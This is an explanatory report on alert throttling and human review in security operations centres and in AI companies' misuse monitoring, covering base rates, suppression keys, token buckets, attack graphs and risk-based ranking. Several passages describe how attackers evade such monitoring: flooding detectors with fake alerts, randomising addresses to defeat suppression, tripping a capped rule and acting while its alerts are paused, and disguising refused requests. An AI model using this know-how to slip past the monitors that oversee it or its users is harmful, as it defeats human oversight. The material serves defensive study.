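# Alert throttling and human review in AI misuse monitoring

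## Why do monitors raise more alerts than people can read?

Alert throttling limits how often warnings from automated detectors reach the people who have to act on them, for instance by holding back repeats of a warning someone has already seen. Security teams have long relied on it because their software monitors far more activity than any staff could follow. Companies that offer large AI models now have the same problem. They scan what users type for signs of fraud, hacking, weapons work or planned violence, and the scans flag more than their reviewers can read. Throttling would shorten the queue, but it could also hide an important warning. How likely that is depends on where the warnings come from.

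### Two settings

The older setting is the security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and investigates alerts. An alert is a notice from an automated detector that something may need a person's attention, such as a machine that suddenly starts probing hundreds of others. Analysts decide which alerts to investigate, in what order, and which to dismiss, which they call triage. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which a first tier of analysts does triage, a second investigates what the first passes up, and a third hunts for intruders and does forensics.

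AI companies often use AI models to detect misuse. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", which are versions of its Claude models that the company has prompted or fine-tuned to recognise particular violations. Several can run at once, each monitoring for one type of harm. A flag is an alert that such a monitor raises about a message, a conversation or an account. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained staff assess flagged material in context and then dismiss it, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* says only that the team "may review" flagged content.

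A firmer promise would be hard to keep. OpenAI has more than a billion active users across its products, according to CTV News' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to go through. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, or about 63,000 a day. If a person spent five minutes on each, that alone would occupy some 650 people full time. (The total includes bans for breaking the terms of service or for using Claude from an unsupported region, so it is a poor measure of dangerous use.)

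Size is only part of the explanation, though. The rest comes from how rare the thing is that the monitors are looking for.

### The base-rate arithmetic

The base rate is the share of monitored activity that is harmful. A false positive is an alert about harmless activity, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless activity that triggers an alert. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. When the base rate is low enough, even a detector with a low false-positive rate has low precision.

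Suppose an AI company handles 100 million conversations a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Its detector catches 95% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. This produces 950 correct flags and almost exactly 100,000 false ones, so only 0.9% of the roughly 100,900 flags are correct. At five minutes a flag, reviewing one day's flags would take about 8,400 hours, enough to fill an eight-hour day for about 1,050 people.

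A better detector helps, but it matters a great deal which way it is better. Catching every harmful conversation instead of 95% of them adds 50 true flags and moves precision from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false-positive rate does much more:

| False-positive rate | Flags a day | Share that are true | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 100,900 | 0.9% | about 1,050 |
| 0.01% | about 10,950 | 8.7% | about 114 |
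| 0.001% | about 1,950 | 49% | about 20 |

So a tenfold improvement removes nine-tenths of the work and still leaves more than ten false flags for every true one. To get to the point where half the flags are true, the company has to push the false-positive rate down to roughly the base rate itself. The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *d* for the detection rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is

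precision = *b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator swamps the first unless *f* is tiny as well.

The 0.1% in the example is realistic. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's newer filters against dangerous requests refused 0.05% of harmless queries over a month of live traffic, and that the earlier version had added 0.38% to refusals of such queries. At 0.05%, the invented company would still need about 530 reviewers. The reported figures count refused queries, not conversations sent to a person, so they are only roughly comparable to the example. A company that runs several detectors at once also gets false positives from each.

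Security researchers have long known that when attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), starts with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who get a wrong result far outnumber the sick. Axelsson then imagines a small computer site that writes a million log entries a day and suffers two intrusions a day, each touching ten entries, for a base rate of 2 in 100,000. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms are true. Lowering the detection rate to 70% only reduces that to 58%. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are true, even with perfect detection. Axelsson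 concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits an intrusion detector's usefulness, and expected the problem to get worse because faster computers would write more log data while intrusions probably wouldn't increase as quickly. Two decades later, Ndichu and colleagues still count this constraint as a primary cause of alert fatigue, in which too many alerts wear analysts down.

All of this depends on the base rate of AI misuse, which is very uncertain. The most serious cases appear to be extremely rare. OpenAI made just over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, or about two a day, though Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company gave no baseline for comparison. Referrals also leave out any misuse that nobody noticed.

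At the other end, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether language models can foresee an AI model's unethical action before it happens, assumes a base rate of 8%. This figure is a rate of malicious user queries, used as the closest available proxy. A monitor counts as informative if it misses at most a quarter of the bad cases and at least 70% of its flags are true at that base rate. A monitor that only just passes can have a false-positive rate of about 2.8%. At the invented company, where harm is far rarer, the same monitor would raise 2.8 million false flags a day alongside 750 true ones.

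Reviewers at a service as large as the invented company's would run out of time whether 8% of conversations were harmful or 1 in 100,000. At 8%, nearly 99% of the original detector's flags would be true, but there would be 7.7 million of them a day, and reading them would take 80,000 people. Most of the difference between the two rates probably comes from how "harmful" is defined, and a company can choose a definition anywhere in between.

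### What one security team's alerts turned out to be

Axelsson's site was hypothetical, and real SOCs rarely let outsiders count their alerts. One exception is the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, whose nine-person SOC monitors thousands of servers and more than 17,000 active users. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analyses 115.6 million alerts from the SOC's network-monitoring software between April 2018 and July 2022, along with the team's forensic reports on successful attacks.

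Up to August 2020 in that period, the software raised about 134,000 alerts a day. From December 2020 the average was about 24,000. In between, the team had begun automatically blocking the addresses behind certain alerts, though a heavy wave of scanning in early 2018 had also inflated the earlier average. Automatic blocking handled 45% of the later alerts and left about 13,800 a day for people. At the five minutes per alert assumed above, nine analysts reading for eight hours would get through 864. These counts already reflect some merging, because the software combines one attacker's scan of many machines into a single alert. When the researchers separated the merged alerts, the later period's total rose from 14.4 million to 49.5 million.

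They then sorted the later alerts by cause. Successful attacks caused 0.01% of them. Failed attacks caused 27%, and nearly all of these were scans for a way in. The researchers couldn't determine the cause of another 24%, which may include attacks that the team missed. The largest group, at 49%, was what SOC analysts call benign triggers.

A benign trigger is a correct detection that needs no action because there was a good reason for the event. At the Illinois centre, 2.7 million of these alerts came from outside firms testing or auditing the centre's defences, whose scans look like an attacker's. Others came from old machines with weak encryption that the team had decided to tolerate. A false positive in the strict sense is an incorrect detection caused by a bad rule or a wrong setting.

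The same distinction applies to AI monitoring. If a user asks a model how to kill a frozen program and a violence monitor flags the word "kill", that is a false positive, and a better classifier would avoid it. But if a security professional asks for code that exploits a known flaw, in order to test an employer's own server, a cyber misuse monitor that flags the request has identified it correctly. A criminal's request may be the same word for word, and the classifier often can't see who is asking or why. OpenAI similarly notes that people ask about violence for historical, educational and preventive reasons, and that automated systems can pick up a signal without fully capturing the intent. The Illinois researchers at least had the testing firms' known addresses to go by, but they still needed two of the centre's analysts to work through the alerts category by category, and sometimes had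 to ask users or administrators what a machine was doing.

This complicates the base-rate explanation. If every alert that correctly identified the activity it flagged counts as true, precision at the Illinois centre was at least 76%. Most of the alerts there were therefore correct but the analysts lacked context for them, and a lower false-positive rate would have left most of them in place. Ndichu and colleagues cite the 0.01% as a practical example of Axelsson's problem, which is fair as far as the rarity of successful attacks goes. The data cover only network alerts at one research centre with an unusually open network, so the exact proportions won't carry over to an AI company, but the distinction between wrong alerts and correct but useless ones should.

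Alerts about failed attempts are harder to classify. In AI monitoring, a failed attempt is a harmful request that the model refuses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), which tested monitors on simulated records of AI agents at work, found that they flag a large share of users whose harmful request the model was about to decline anyway. A reviewer who reads such a flag will often find that no harm resulted, but the flag can still be useful, because a refused user can come back with a better disguised request. Something similar happened at the Illinois centre in November 2021, when an attacker got into a database server through an account with no password. Yang and colleagues searched the logs for the attacker's address and found that it had scanned the network on five separate days about a month earlier, raising five alerts. Nobody had acted on them, and there seems to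 have been little reason to, among so many other scans.

### Alerts and campaigns

The arithmetic so far treats every true alert as equally valuable, and the Illinois data show how misleading that is. The 1,114 true alerts of the later period came from just three attacks. The database break-in set off 1,101 of them in under four hours, as the attacker used the captured server to scan other machines and guess passwords. A second attack set off 12. The third, in which somebody used an internal account to mine bitcoin, set off one. If a filter had held back a thousand alerts from the break-in, the analysts would have lost very little. If it had held back that single mining alert, they could have lost the whole case. (No filter could have helped with some of the others: of the 11 successful attacks across the full four years, four raised no relevant network alert at all.)

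AI companies usually need to find campaigns, meaning linked activity by one actor or group towards one goal, which may use many accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network of accounts that posed as a dating agency to defraud young men in Indonesia. Its operators typed some prompts into ChatGPT by hand and also used an automated chatbot. An operation like that might produce hundreds of near-identical flags, or a few scattered ones that look unrelated. Reviewers who can read only one flag in a hundred will miss most flags, but that is acceptable if the ones they read still lead them to most of the campaigns. Whether limiting alerts works therefore depends on which flags it keeps.

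## How do security teams suppress, merge and cap alerts?

Security products offer several ways to shorten an alert queue, and each gives up different information. The differences are easiest to see by running one stream of alerts through all of them. Suppose a company's monitoring software raises these eight alerts in one morning:

| Alert | Time | Rule | Account | Machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
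| 1 | 9:00 | Failed logins | A | Mail server |
| 2 | 9:02 | Failed logins | A | Mail server |
| 3 | 9:04 | Failed logins | A | Payroll server |
| 4 | 9:05 | Failed logins | B | Mail server |
| 5 | 9:06 | Failed logins | A | Mail server |
| 6 | 9:20 | Large download | A | Payroll server |
| 7 | 10:10 | Failed logins | A | Mail server |
| 8 | 10:12 | Failed logins | C | Mail server |

A rule is a pattern that the software looks for, here a burst of wrong passwords or an unusually large transfer of files. Most of these alerts could come from people who have forgotten their passwords. But alerts 3 and 6 together suggest that somebody guessed account A's password and copied files from the payroll server, which makes alert 6 the most important one for the analysts to see.

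### Suppression by key and window

The simplest method is to hold back repeated alerts. It needs a suppression key, the fields that determine whether a new alert counts as a repeat, and a suppression window, which is how long the software holds back repeats. When an alert goes through, it opens a window, and the software holds back any alert with the same values in those fields until the window closes.

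In this example, the key is the rule plus the account, and the window is one hour. Alert 1 passes and opens a window that lasts until 10:00. Alerts 2, 3 and 5 have the same key, so they are suppressed. Alert 4 passes because it has a different account, and alert 6 passes because it has a different rule. By 10:10 the first window has closed, so alert 7 passes, as does alert 8 for account C. The analysts get five of the eight alerts, including the download but not the earlier attempt on the payroll server.

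The choice of key changes which alerts pass. If the key is the account alone, alert 1 also holds back alert 6, and the analysts never see the download. If the key is the rule alone, only alerts 1, 6 and 7 pass, and the analysts see nothing from accounts B and C. If the key combines rule, account and machine, six alerts pass and only the exact repeats, 2 and 5, are held back.

Google Cloud's *Configure alert suppression*, a manual page for its security operations product, gives an example rule that detects connections to certain Windows file shares, which are folders or services that a computer makes available over a network. The rule groups one user's activity on one machine over an hour into a single detection that lists the shares involved. It then suppresses further detections for that user and machine for 24 hours. A one-hour suppression window would have no effect, since the rule already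 produces at most one detection an hour for each user and machine. Because suppression depends only on the user and machine, there is no new detection if the user opens a different share on the same machine five hours later.

Humio's *Setting Alert Throttle Period*, from the manual for the log-search product LogScale, explains the same idea with two machines that run out of disk space. The key is the machine's name and the window is an hour. When machine 1 fills up, it triggers an alert. The search keeps finding the problem each time it runs but triggers no more alerts about machine 1 within the hour. When machine 2 fills up a little later, the search finds both machines but alerts only about machine 2. If machine 1 is still full after an hour, it triggers another alert.

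To do this, the software has to store every key value it has recently seen, which takes memory. LogScale stores up to 100 values by default for its older type of alert. Beyond that, alerts may fire more often than the window should allow. A key with far more values, such as the account name at a large online service, would therefore suppress fewer alerts than its settings suggest. Administrators can raise the limit, but according to Humio's *ALERT_MAX_THROTTLE_FIELD_VALUES_STORED*, setting it too high slows the intake of logs and can eventually bring down the whole system.

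Other mistakes make the software suppress too much. If an administrator of Splunk's security product enters a field name that doesn't exist in the search results, Splunk throttles every result, because the missing field is empty in all of them. According to *Suppress detection alerts*, Elastic's rival product lets the administrator choose whether to group events that lack the field or raise a separate alert for each.

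Humio warns that a standard alert may miss events if its throttle period is longer than the period it searches. Suppose an alert searches the past hour, triggers at 9:00, and is then throttled until noon. The noon search goes back only to 11:00, so an event at 9:30 never triggers an alert, even if it was very different from the first event.

Several rules can also share one suppression window. Splunk's *Throttle alerts* describes suppression groups, in which one alert silences all the others. This is useful when several rules react to the same data, but if the failed-login and download rules were in one group, alert 1 could suppress alert 6.

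### Letting an alert through when something is new

When an ordinary one-hour suppression window ends, analysts get another alert about an old problem even if nothing has changed. Splunk's dynamic throttling compares new results with earlier ones and can let an alert through when they differ. It is part of risk-based alerting, which raises an alert about a user or machine when smaller suspicious events involving that user or machine add up.

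Such systems tend to repeat alerts because they keep recalculating over a moving time window. According to Splunk's *Deduplicate Notable Events*, an alert can recur when new events arrive or when old ones drop out of the window.

Splunk's *Suppressing false positives using alert throttling*, from the product's version 7 manual, suggests holding back repeat alerts with the same key for six hours. The key consists of the user or machine, its type, the number of sources that have contributed events, and the numbers of attack tactics and techniques those events represent. More of the same activity leaves these counts unchanged, so the software holds the alert back. When a new kind of activity raises one of the counts, the key changes and the software lets the alert through.

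A simple version for the eight alerts would use the account and the number of different rules it has set off so far. Alert 1 passes with a count of one. Alerts 2, 3 and 5 leave the count at one, so they don't pass. Alert 6 raises it to two and passes. Alert 7 leaves it at two and doesn't pass, since the six hours aren't over. Alerts 4 and 8 pass because they are the first for accounts B and C. In total, four alerts get through, including the download, which is one fewer than before.

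But if one kind of activity drops out of the search period just as another comes in, the count of kinds stays the same and the new activity may go unreported. As a partial remedy, Splunk's manual suggests adding a short description of each event to the key. Its example cuts off the end of the description, where the file and user names are, so a user who sets off the same data-leak warning with two different files would still produce only one alert. Leaving the file names in would catch the second file but also let through many more alerts.

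Suppression can also depend on how an analyst handled an earlier alert. Splunk's software can suppress a new alert if an analyst judged a similar one to be a false positive. In Elastic, by contrast, closing an alert ends its suppression window by default, so the next match raises a new one. If an analyst closed alert 1 at 9:03, alert 3 would get through a minute later. Elastic's approach produces more repeat alerts but reduces the damage from a wrong verdict.

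Splunk itself says to use throttling "with discretion", because it can keep signs of a real threat from surfacing.

### Replacing repeats with a count

Deduplication combines alerts that the software judges to be the same into one, and a counter can record how many there were. System logs have done this for decades. When a program writes the same line repeatedly, the log shows it once, followed by "last message repeated N times".

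The method depends on which messages count as the same. rsyslog, a widely used logging program, merges messages only if their text, machine, program and process number all match. According to rsyslog's *$RepeatedMsgReduction*, versions before 7.3.2 ignored where a message came from, so they could merge identical-looking messages from two different processes. Very old versions didn't include the repeated message in the summary line.

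This would not shorten the list of eight alerts. Only alert 2 repeats the one directly before it, and a line noting the repeat would replace it. Alert 5 matches alerts 1 and 2 except for the time, but it would stay because other alerts came in between.

Elastic's version groups events with the same values in chosen fields, even if they aren't consecutive, then creates one alert for the group and shows how many it suppressed. With the one-hour window and the key of rule and account, the analysts again get alerts 1, 4, 6, 7 and 8, but they can now see on alert 1 that three more were suppressed. They still have to open the underlying events to find out that one of the three concerned the payroll server. If they open Elastic's timeline from the alert, it shows all the suppressed events for custom query rules, but only those tied to the created alert for other rules.

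Rsyslog, a logging program, can replace repeated messages with a summary line, but its developers consider this feature a mistake and leave it off by default. They write that it worked when logs were small and people read them, but that most analysis tools need the individual messages and can't interpret the summary line. FreeBSD, an operating system with a similar feature, lets users turn it off when the log goes to another program. A security team would have the same problem if it merged alerts before passing them to software that looks for patterns across accounts.

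### Grouping into cases

Grouping collects related alerts into one case and keeps each alert readable. Analysts open fewer cases but have the same number of alerts to read.

Google's product needs only one shared detail to group alerts into a case. In an example from Google Cloud's *Configure alert grouping*, a case called "Malware Found" receives an alert at 10:00 about suspicious traffic to a machine. An hour later, an alert about a changed user account involves the same machine, so the software adds it to the case. An analyst who saw the two alerts separately might not have connected them.

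This rule puts all eight alerts in one case when account and machine are the details to match. Alert 3 joins through account A, and alert 4 through the mail server. Unlike the earlier methods, the rule gathers the evidence about the payroll server in one place, but it also brings in accounts B and C, whose owners may have nothing to do with the payroll server activity. A machine that everybody uses will connect almost any alerts, and Google lets administrators exclude such details from grouping.

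Microsoft's *Create a scheduled analytics rule from scratch* recommends a stricter approach for its Sentinel product, grouping alerts only if all the mapped details match. The setting applies only to alerts from a single rule. With a two-hour limit, the eight alerts would become five cases, with alerts 1, 2, 5 and 7 in one case and each of the others in its own. This would separate accounts B and C, but it would also separate alerts 3 and 6, which concern the same account and machine but come from different rules.

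Cases also have limits on time and size. Google's software groups alerts that occur within a window of 30 minutes to 24 hours. Google gives the maximum as 30 alerts per case, but its *Understand service limits for Google SecOps* lists a default of 20 and a maximum of 90. Microsoft allows 150. In both products, any excess alerts go into a new case, so a large enough attack will still be split across several cases.

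### The token bucket

None of these methods guarantees that the queue will be small enough for the staff to handle. If a thousand accounts each set off one alert, a key that includes the account will let all thousand through. A token bucket does limit how many alerts get through. Network engineers use it to control how much data a sender can put on a line, and the same arithmetic applies to alerts.

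The bucket is a counter that holds at most *b* tokens and gains *r* tokens a second until it is full. Each alert needs one token to pass. After a quiet spell the bucket is full, so a burst of *b* alerts can go through at once. After that, alerts can pass only as fast as new tokens arrive. In any period of *T* seconds,

alerts passed ≤ *b* + *r* × *T*

At most *b* + *r* × *T* alerts can pass in a period of length *T*, because the bucket starts with at most *b* tokens, gains at most *r* × *T* during the period, and loses one for every alert that passes. *Controlled-Load Network* (Wroclawski, 1997), an Internet standard, uses the same formula to define how much data a sender may transmit.

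Suppose the bucket for the eight alerts holds three tokens and gains one every 30 minutes. It starts full, so alerts 1, 2 and 3 pass and leave it almost empty. Alerts 4, 5 and 6 fail because they arrive before it holds a whole token again. By 10:10 it has more than two tokens, enough for alerts 7 and 8. The formula allows 3 + 72/30 = 5.4 alerts in the 72 minutes, and five pass. The key of rule and account also let five through, but this time the download isn't among them. The bucket treats all alerts the same regardless of content, so alerts 1 and 2 use up tokens that could have gone to alert 6, the download.

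The design determines what happens to the other three alerts. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a textbook chapter, lists three options: drop the excess, delay it until there are enough tokens, or mark it and send it on, perhaps at lower priority. If the software delays alerts and releases them in order, alert 4 gets through at 9:30, alert 5 at 10:00 and alert 6 at 10:30. The analysts then learn about the download 70 minutes after it set off the alert.

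A team could set the rate to the number of alerts its staff can read. The earlier estimate for the Illinois centre was 864 a day, or 0.01 a second. With *b* = 100, at most 136 alerts would pass in any hour and 964 in any day. But the roughly 13,800 alerts a day left for people to review there would keep the bucket nearly empty. If the software dropped the excess, only about one alert in 16 would get through, and the single alert about bitcoin mining would have had roughly that chance. If the software delayed the excess instead, the backlog would grow by almost 13,000 alerts a day.

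Giving each account its own bucket would stop one noisy account from using up everyone's tokens. But with *N* accounts, as many as *N* × (*b* + *r* × *T*) alerts could pass, so the total would again depend on the number of accounts, which is what the bucket was supposed to prevent. Accounts also couldn't use each other's spare tokens.

### Caps on a single rule

When one badly written rule produces most of the alerts, it makes sense to limit that rule alone. The security company Sekoia does this automatically. According to Sekoia's *Alerts*, a rule that produces 30 distinct alerts within 30 seconds can raise no new ones for the next 30 minutes. Alerts similar to an existing one don't count towards the 30. If the rule exceeds the threshold again during the pause, the 30 minutes start over. Other rules keep working, and the team can ask to be notified when a pause begins.

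Eight alerts in 72 minutes wouldn't come close to this limit. A smaller limit of three distinct alerts in ten minutes would silence the failed-login rule at 9:05, after alerts for account A on two servers and account B on one. The download would still produce an alert, because it falls under a different rule. But if somebody started guessing account D's password at 9:10, analysts would get no new alert about it. An attacker who knew the threshold could also trigger a rule on purpose and then act while its alerts were paused.

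Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic for attacks, builds alert limits into its detection rules. Suricata's *Thresholding Keywords* describes a rule that alerts at most once every three minutes for each machine with an outdated browser. Another rule doesn't alert until a server has sent ten emails within a minute, so a spammer who sends nine a minute never triggers it. A third setting, called "backoff", can alert on the 1st, 10th, 100th and 1,000th match. Suricata offers backoff only within a single network connection, so it couldn't have handled the Illinois database break-in as a whole. Applied across connections, the same method would have reduced that attack's 1,101 alerts to four and still shown analysts roughly how large the burst was. When Suricata also blocks traffic, the limits apply only to alerts, and it still blocks every matching packet.

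### Withheld and discarded alerts

Products use the same words for different things. Splunk's manual for version 8 distinguishes suppression, which hides an alert that the system has already stored, from throttling, which stops the system from creating it. Suppressed alerts still appear in the counts on an audit page. Managers can also include them in their statistics to check whether the team has overlooked something, though this option is off by default. Elsewhere Splunk uses "suppression" as another name for throttling, so a team can't tell from the label alone which of the two it has.

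Even if an alert was never created, analysts may still be able to find the activity later if the underlying events remain. Sekoia keeps these events visible during a pause and marks them as rate-limited. Microsoft's Sentinel can stop running a rule's search for up to 24 hours after an alert. The events stay in the logs, but if the resumed search looks back over a shorter period than the pause, part of the pause goes unexamined until somebody searches it by hand.

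The manual for Logstash, Elastic's tool for processing logs, gives two examples that label excess events "throttled". One then deletes the labelled events, while the other stores everything and only leaves the labelled events out of the emails to staff. An operator's inbox would look much the same in both cases, but only the second keeps the excess events for later investigation. Google's product also discards some data, removing any events beyond the first 500 from an alert.

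Analysts may need those records long after the event, as the Illinois researchers did when they traced the database attacker's earlier scans. Keeping every record lets analysts find out later what a limit hid. In the meantime, they can act only on the alerts that reach them. The table below shows what reaches them under the methods and settings used above.

| Method | Content | Count | Timing | Variety of rules | Accounts |
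|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression by rule and account | First alert in each window | Lost | Start of each window | Kept | Kept |
| Dynamic throttling | First alert of each new kind | Lost | First appearance of each kind | Mostly kept | Kept |
| Deduplication by rule and account, with a counter | One example | Kept | Start of each window | Kept | Kept |
| Grouping into cases | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept | Kept |
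| Token bucket, excess dropped | Only of alerts that pass | Lost | Gaps during floods | Left to chance | Left to chance |
| Token bucket, excess delayed | Kept, but late | Kept, but late | Original times kept, delivery late | Kept, but late | Kept, but late |
| Cap on one rule | Only until the pause | Lost during the pause | Start of the flood | Other rules kept | New ones lost during the pause |

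## Do these methods keep real attacks in view?

The methods in the last section all shorten the queue, but they are useful only if the remaining alerts still lead analysts to the attacks. This is hardest when an attacker fills the queue on purpose.

### Floods of bogus alerts

In March 2001 the FBI issued a warning about Stick, a program that used the published rules of Snort, a free intrusion detector, to produce traffic that looked like attacks. The detector would then raise an alert for each one. Tedesco and Aickelin (2013), in *Adaptive Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems*, list three possible results. The detector's disk fills up, or it raises alerts faster than it can record them, or analysts can no longer tell the real attacks from the false ones. (The paper's date is misleading, since its newest reference is from 2003.)

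Snort's developers made flooding harder by having the software ignore traffic outside an established connection. An attacker then had to send at least three packets for each alert and find a machine on the network that would reply. But some real attacks need only one packet, so the rules for those attacks still have to trigger on a single packet. Flooding programs could also randomise details such as the source address. If the suppression key included that address, every fake alert would then count as new.

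A token bucket limits the number of alerts regardless of the packets' addresses. Tedesco and Aickelin tested one on a recorded flood of 587,482 packets in 80 seconds. Without a limit, the detector raised 300,299 alerts. With a bucket that held ten tokens and gained one a second, it raised 109, and the log shrank from 472 megabytes to 172 kilobytes.

If a real attack had set off an alert in the same bucket, the throttle would almost certainly have dropped that alert too. The flood produced about 3,750 alerts for every new token, so an alert in the middle of it had roughly a 1 in 3,750 chance of getting through. Tedesco and Aickelin (2008) warn in *Strategic Alert Throttling for Intrusion Detection Systems* that a plain rate limit can drop important alerts and even help attackers hide.

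Their remedy is to attach the buckets to an attack graph, a map of the steps an intruder could take through a particular network. Software builds the map from a scan of the machines' known weaknesses. Each step is one weakness on one machine, and the links show which steps make others possible. For instance, an intruder might have to take over the web server before reaching the database behind it. When an alert arrives, the software finds its step and follows the links back to look for earlier alerts from steps that could have made this one possible.

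To reconstruct an attack, the software needs only the latest alert at each step, so repeats add little. Each step therefore gets its own bucket. A flood of alerts about the web server uses up only the web server's tokens, so a single alert about the database still passes. Alerts that don't fit anywhere on the map share one bucket per rule. When a bucket is empty, a counter records how many alerts it has held back.

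Tedesco and Aickelin tested this on what appears to be the same recording, with buckets that let through 2 alerts a second and bursts of 20. Alerts fell from 300,741 to 696, and the log shrank from 475 megabytes to about 1. The program finished in 12.8 seconds instead of 18.5, mainly because it spent less time waiting for the disk.

These results cover alert volume and running time. The researchers didn't measure whether a real attack among the alerts would have stayed in view, and they couldn't have done so with this recording. According to their companion paper, *Data Reduction in Intrusion Alert Correlation* (2008), the data contained no multi-step attacks, so they added some plausible later steps to the map by hand. They infer from the method's design that it doesn't miss key attacks.

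The design has gaps. If the scan missed a weakness, it isn't on the map, so an alert about it goes into the rule's shared bucket, where a flood can crowd it out. If the real attack uses the same step as the flood, analysts may see it only as part of a count. The more steps a flood touches, the more alerts get through. One bucket could pass at most 20 + 2 × 80 = 180 alerts in 80 seconds, so the 696 alerts must have come through at least four. According to the companion paper, the leftover alerts can also make the reconstructed attack very confusing to look at.

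The adaptive version of the software can store the first excess alert, a count of the repeats and the time between one and the next. The researchers calculated that this would take 755 kilobytes for the whole flood, about four times as much as dropping the excess but only a six-hundredth of the full log. No information is lost if the alerts are identical apart from their times. If the addresses vary, the software can store those changes too, using some extra space. Disk space is therefore rarely a good reason to discard the alerts a throttle holds back, though somebody still has to find time to review them.

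In *RADAMS*, Huang and Zhu (2021) modelled an operator who examines one alert at a time while real attacks and feints (low-effort fake attacks meant to distract) arrive every 6 to 15 seconds. Recognising a real attack takes 15 to 20 seconds on average. Each new alert adds to the operator's stress and may lead the operator to abandon the current one.

When the operator opens an alert, the system can make up to three of the following alerts less noticeable, for example by showing them in a pale colour or without a sound, but it deletes none. The operator is then more likely to finish the current alert but less likely to notice the next. In simulations, this reduced the expected loss by 16% to 20%, depending on the kind of alert. But it brought no improvement when feints cost a tenth as much as real attacks and made up more than 80% of the total, as in a flood of cheap feints.

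No real operators took part, and the result depends on assumed costs, such as $300 for every alert the operator leaves unopened or unfinished. As Huang and Zhu raised that cost, the best policy was to quiet fewer of the less critical alerts, and eventually none.

### Ranking alerts by what surrounds them

Most alert queues are too long for analysts to read in full, even when nobody is flooding them. Risk-based alerting chooses which alerts they read by looking at what else has happened around the same user or machine. Security teams have reported that it cut alerts by 80% in one case and 800-fold in another. But those figures only measure the number of alerts, and a team could achieve the same cuts while missing attacks.

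Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) ran the first systematic test of risk-based alerting in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*. Commercial products usually raise a new alert when a risk score passes a threshold. The researchers instead scored and ranked every original alert, so they could evaluate every possible threshold at once.

Their main measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0.5 for a random one, and 0 if every false alert ranks above every true one.

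The researchers tested five hypotheses about what distinguishes a true alert. Severity is the rating that the detection rule's writer gave it. Accumulation is the number of alerts about the same machine at around the same time, and variety is the number of different rules that produced them. Rarity favours kinds of alert that seldom occur. Irregularity favours kinds that don't recur at regular intervals, because many harmless automated tasks run on a schedule.

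The eight alerts in the last section's example show how accumulation and variety differ. Suppose the software counts alerts about the same machine within half an hour of each alert. The mail server had four failed-login alerts between 9:00 and 9:06, so accumulation ranks those highest. The payroll server's two alerts, the only ones that point to a break-in, came from different rules, so variety ranks those highest.

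Uetz and colleagues used eight datasets of 170 to about 23,000 alerts each. They tried windows of a minute, an hour and a day for every hypothesis except severity, which doesn't need a window. The table gives the mean AUROC for the best window.

| Method | Best window | Mean AUROC | Datasets better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | None | 0.72 | 6 of 8 |
| Accumulation | One minute | 0.81 | 7 of 8 |
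| Variety | One hour | 0.87 | 8 of 8 |
| Rarity | One day | 0.48 | 3 of 8 |
| Irregularity | One day | 0.57 | 5 of 8 |
| All five combined, on unseen datasets | As above | 0.92 | 8 of 8 |
| The same, using only earlier alerts | As above | 0.75 | 7 of 8 |

The combination is a weighted average of the five scores. To test it fairly, the researchers set the weights for each dataset using only the other seven. Variety had an average weight of 44% and accumulation 24%. Leaving out rarity and irregularity gave a mean of 0.93, so three simple scores did about as well as all five.

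The gain can be large for a team with little time. One dataset has 9,186 alerts, of which 44 are true. Analysts who read only the top 10% of the combined ranking would see 43 of the 44, compared with about 29 if they sorted by severity and about four if they chose at random. In another dataset, with 51 true alerts among 1,819, the combined ranking put 50 in the top 10%, while severity put about eight there.

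Ranking alerts by rarity did badly because a rare attack can still set off many alerts. In one dataset, successful mail logins caused 62% of all alerts, all of them false. Another 31% were true alerts from web server errors, which the attack produced in two short bursts. In any short period around the attack, true alerts were therefore more common than false ones, so this method ranked the alerts in almost exactly the wrong order.

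But rarity worked very well in the dataset with only 44 true alerts, where its AUROC was 0.99 with a one-day window, while accumulation reached only 0.66 at best. That dataset also had the smallest share of true alerts, about 0.5%, which makes it the closest to the Illinois centre's 0.01%. Rarity's low average may therefore reflect noisy attacks in test datasets more than what a SOC would see.

A deeper problem is that these AUROC scores count alerts rather than attacks, and each dataset comes from a single staged attack with several steps. An analyst who saw 29 of the 44 true alerts would probably have found the attack as surely as one who saw 43. The test can't show whether the ranking would also have found a second, quieter attack happening at the same time. Both accumulation and variety would have given the lone bitcoin-mining alert at the Illinois centre a low score if nothing else about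 the machine looked suspicious. The researchers also calculated versions of their measures that give each type of alert equal weight, and these mostly stayed high, but they don't count attacks either.

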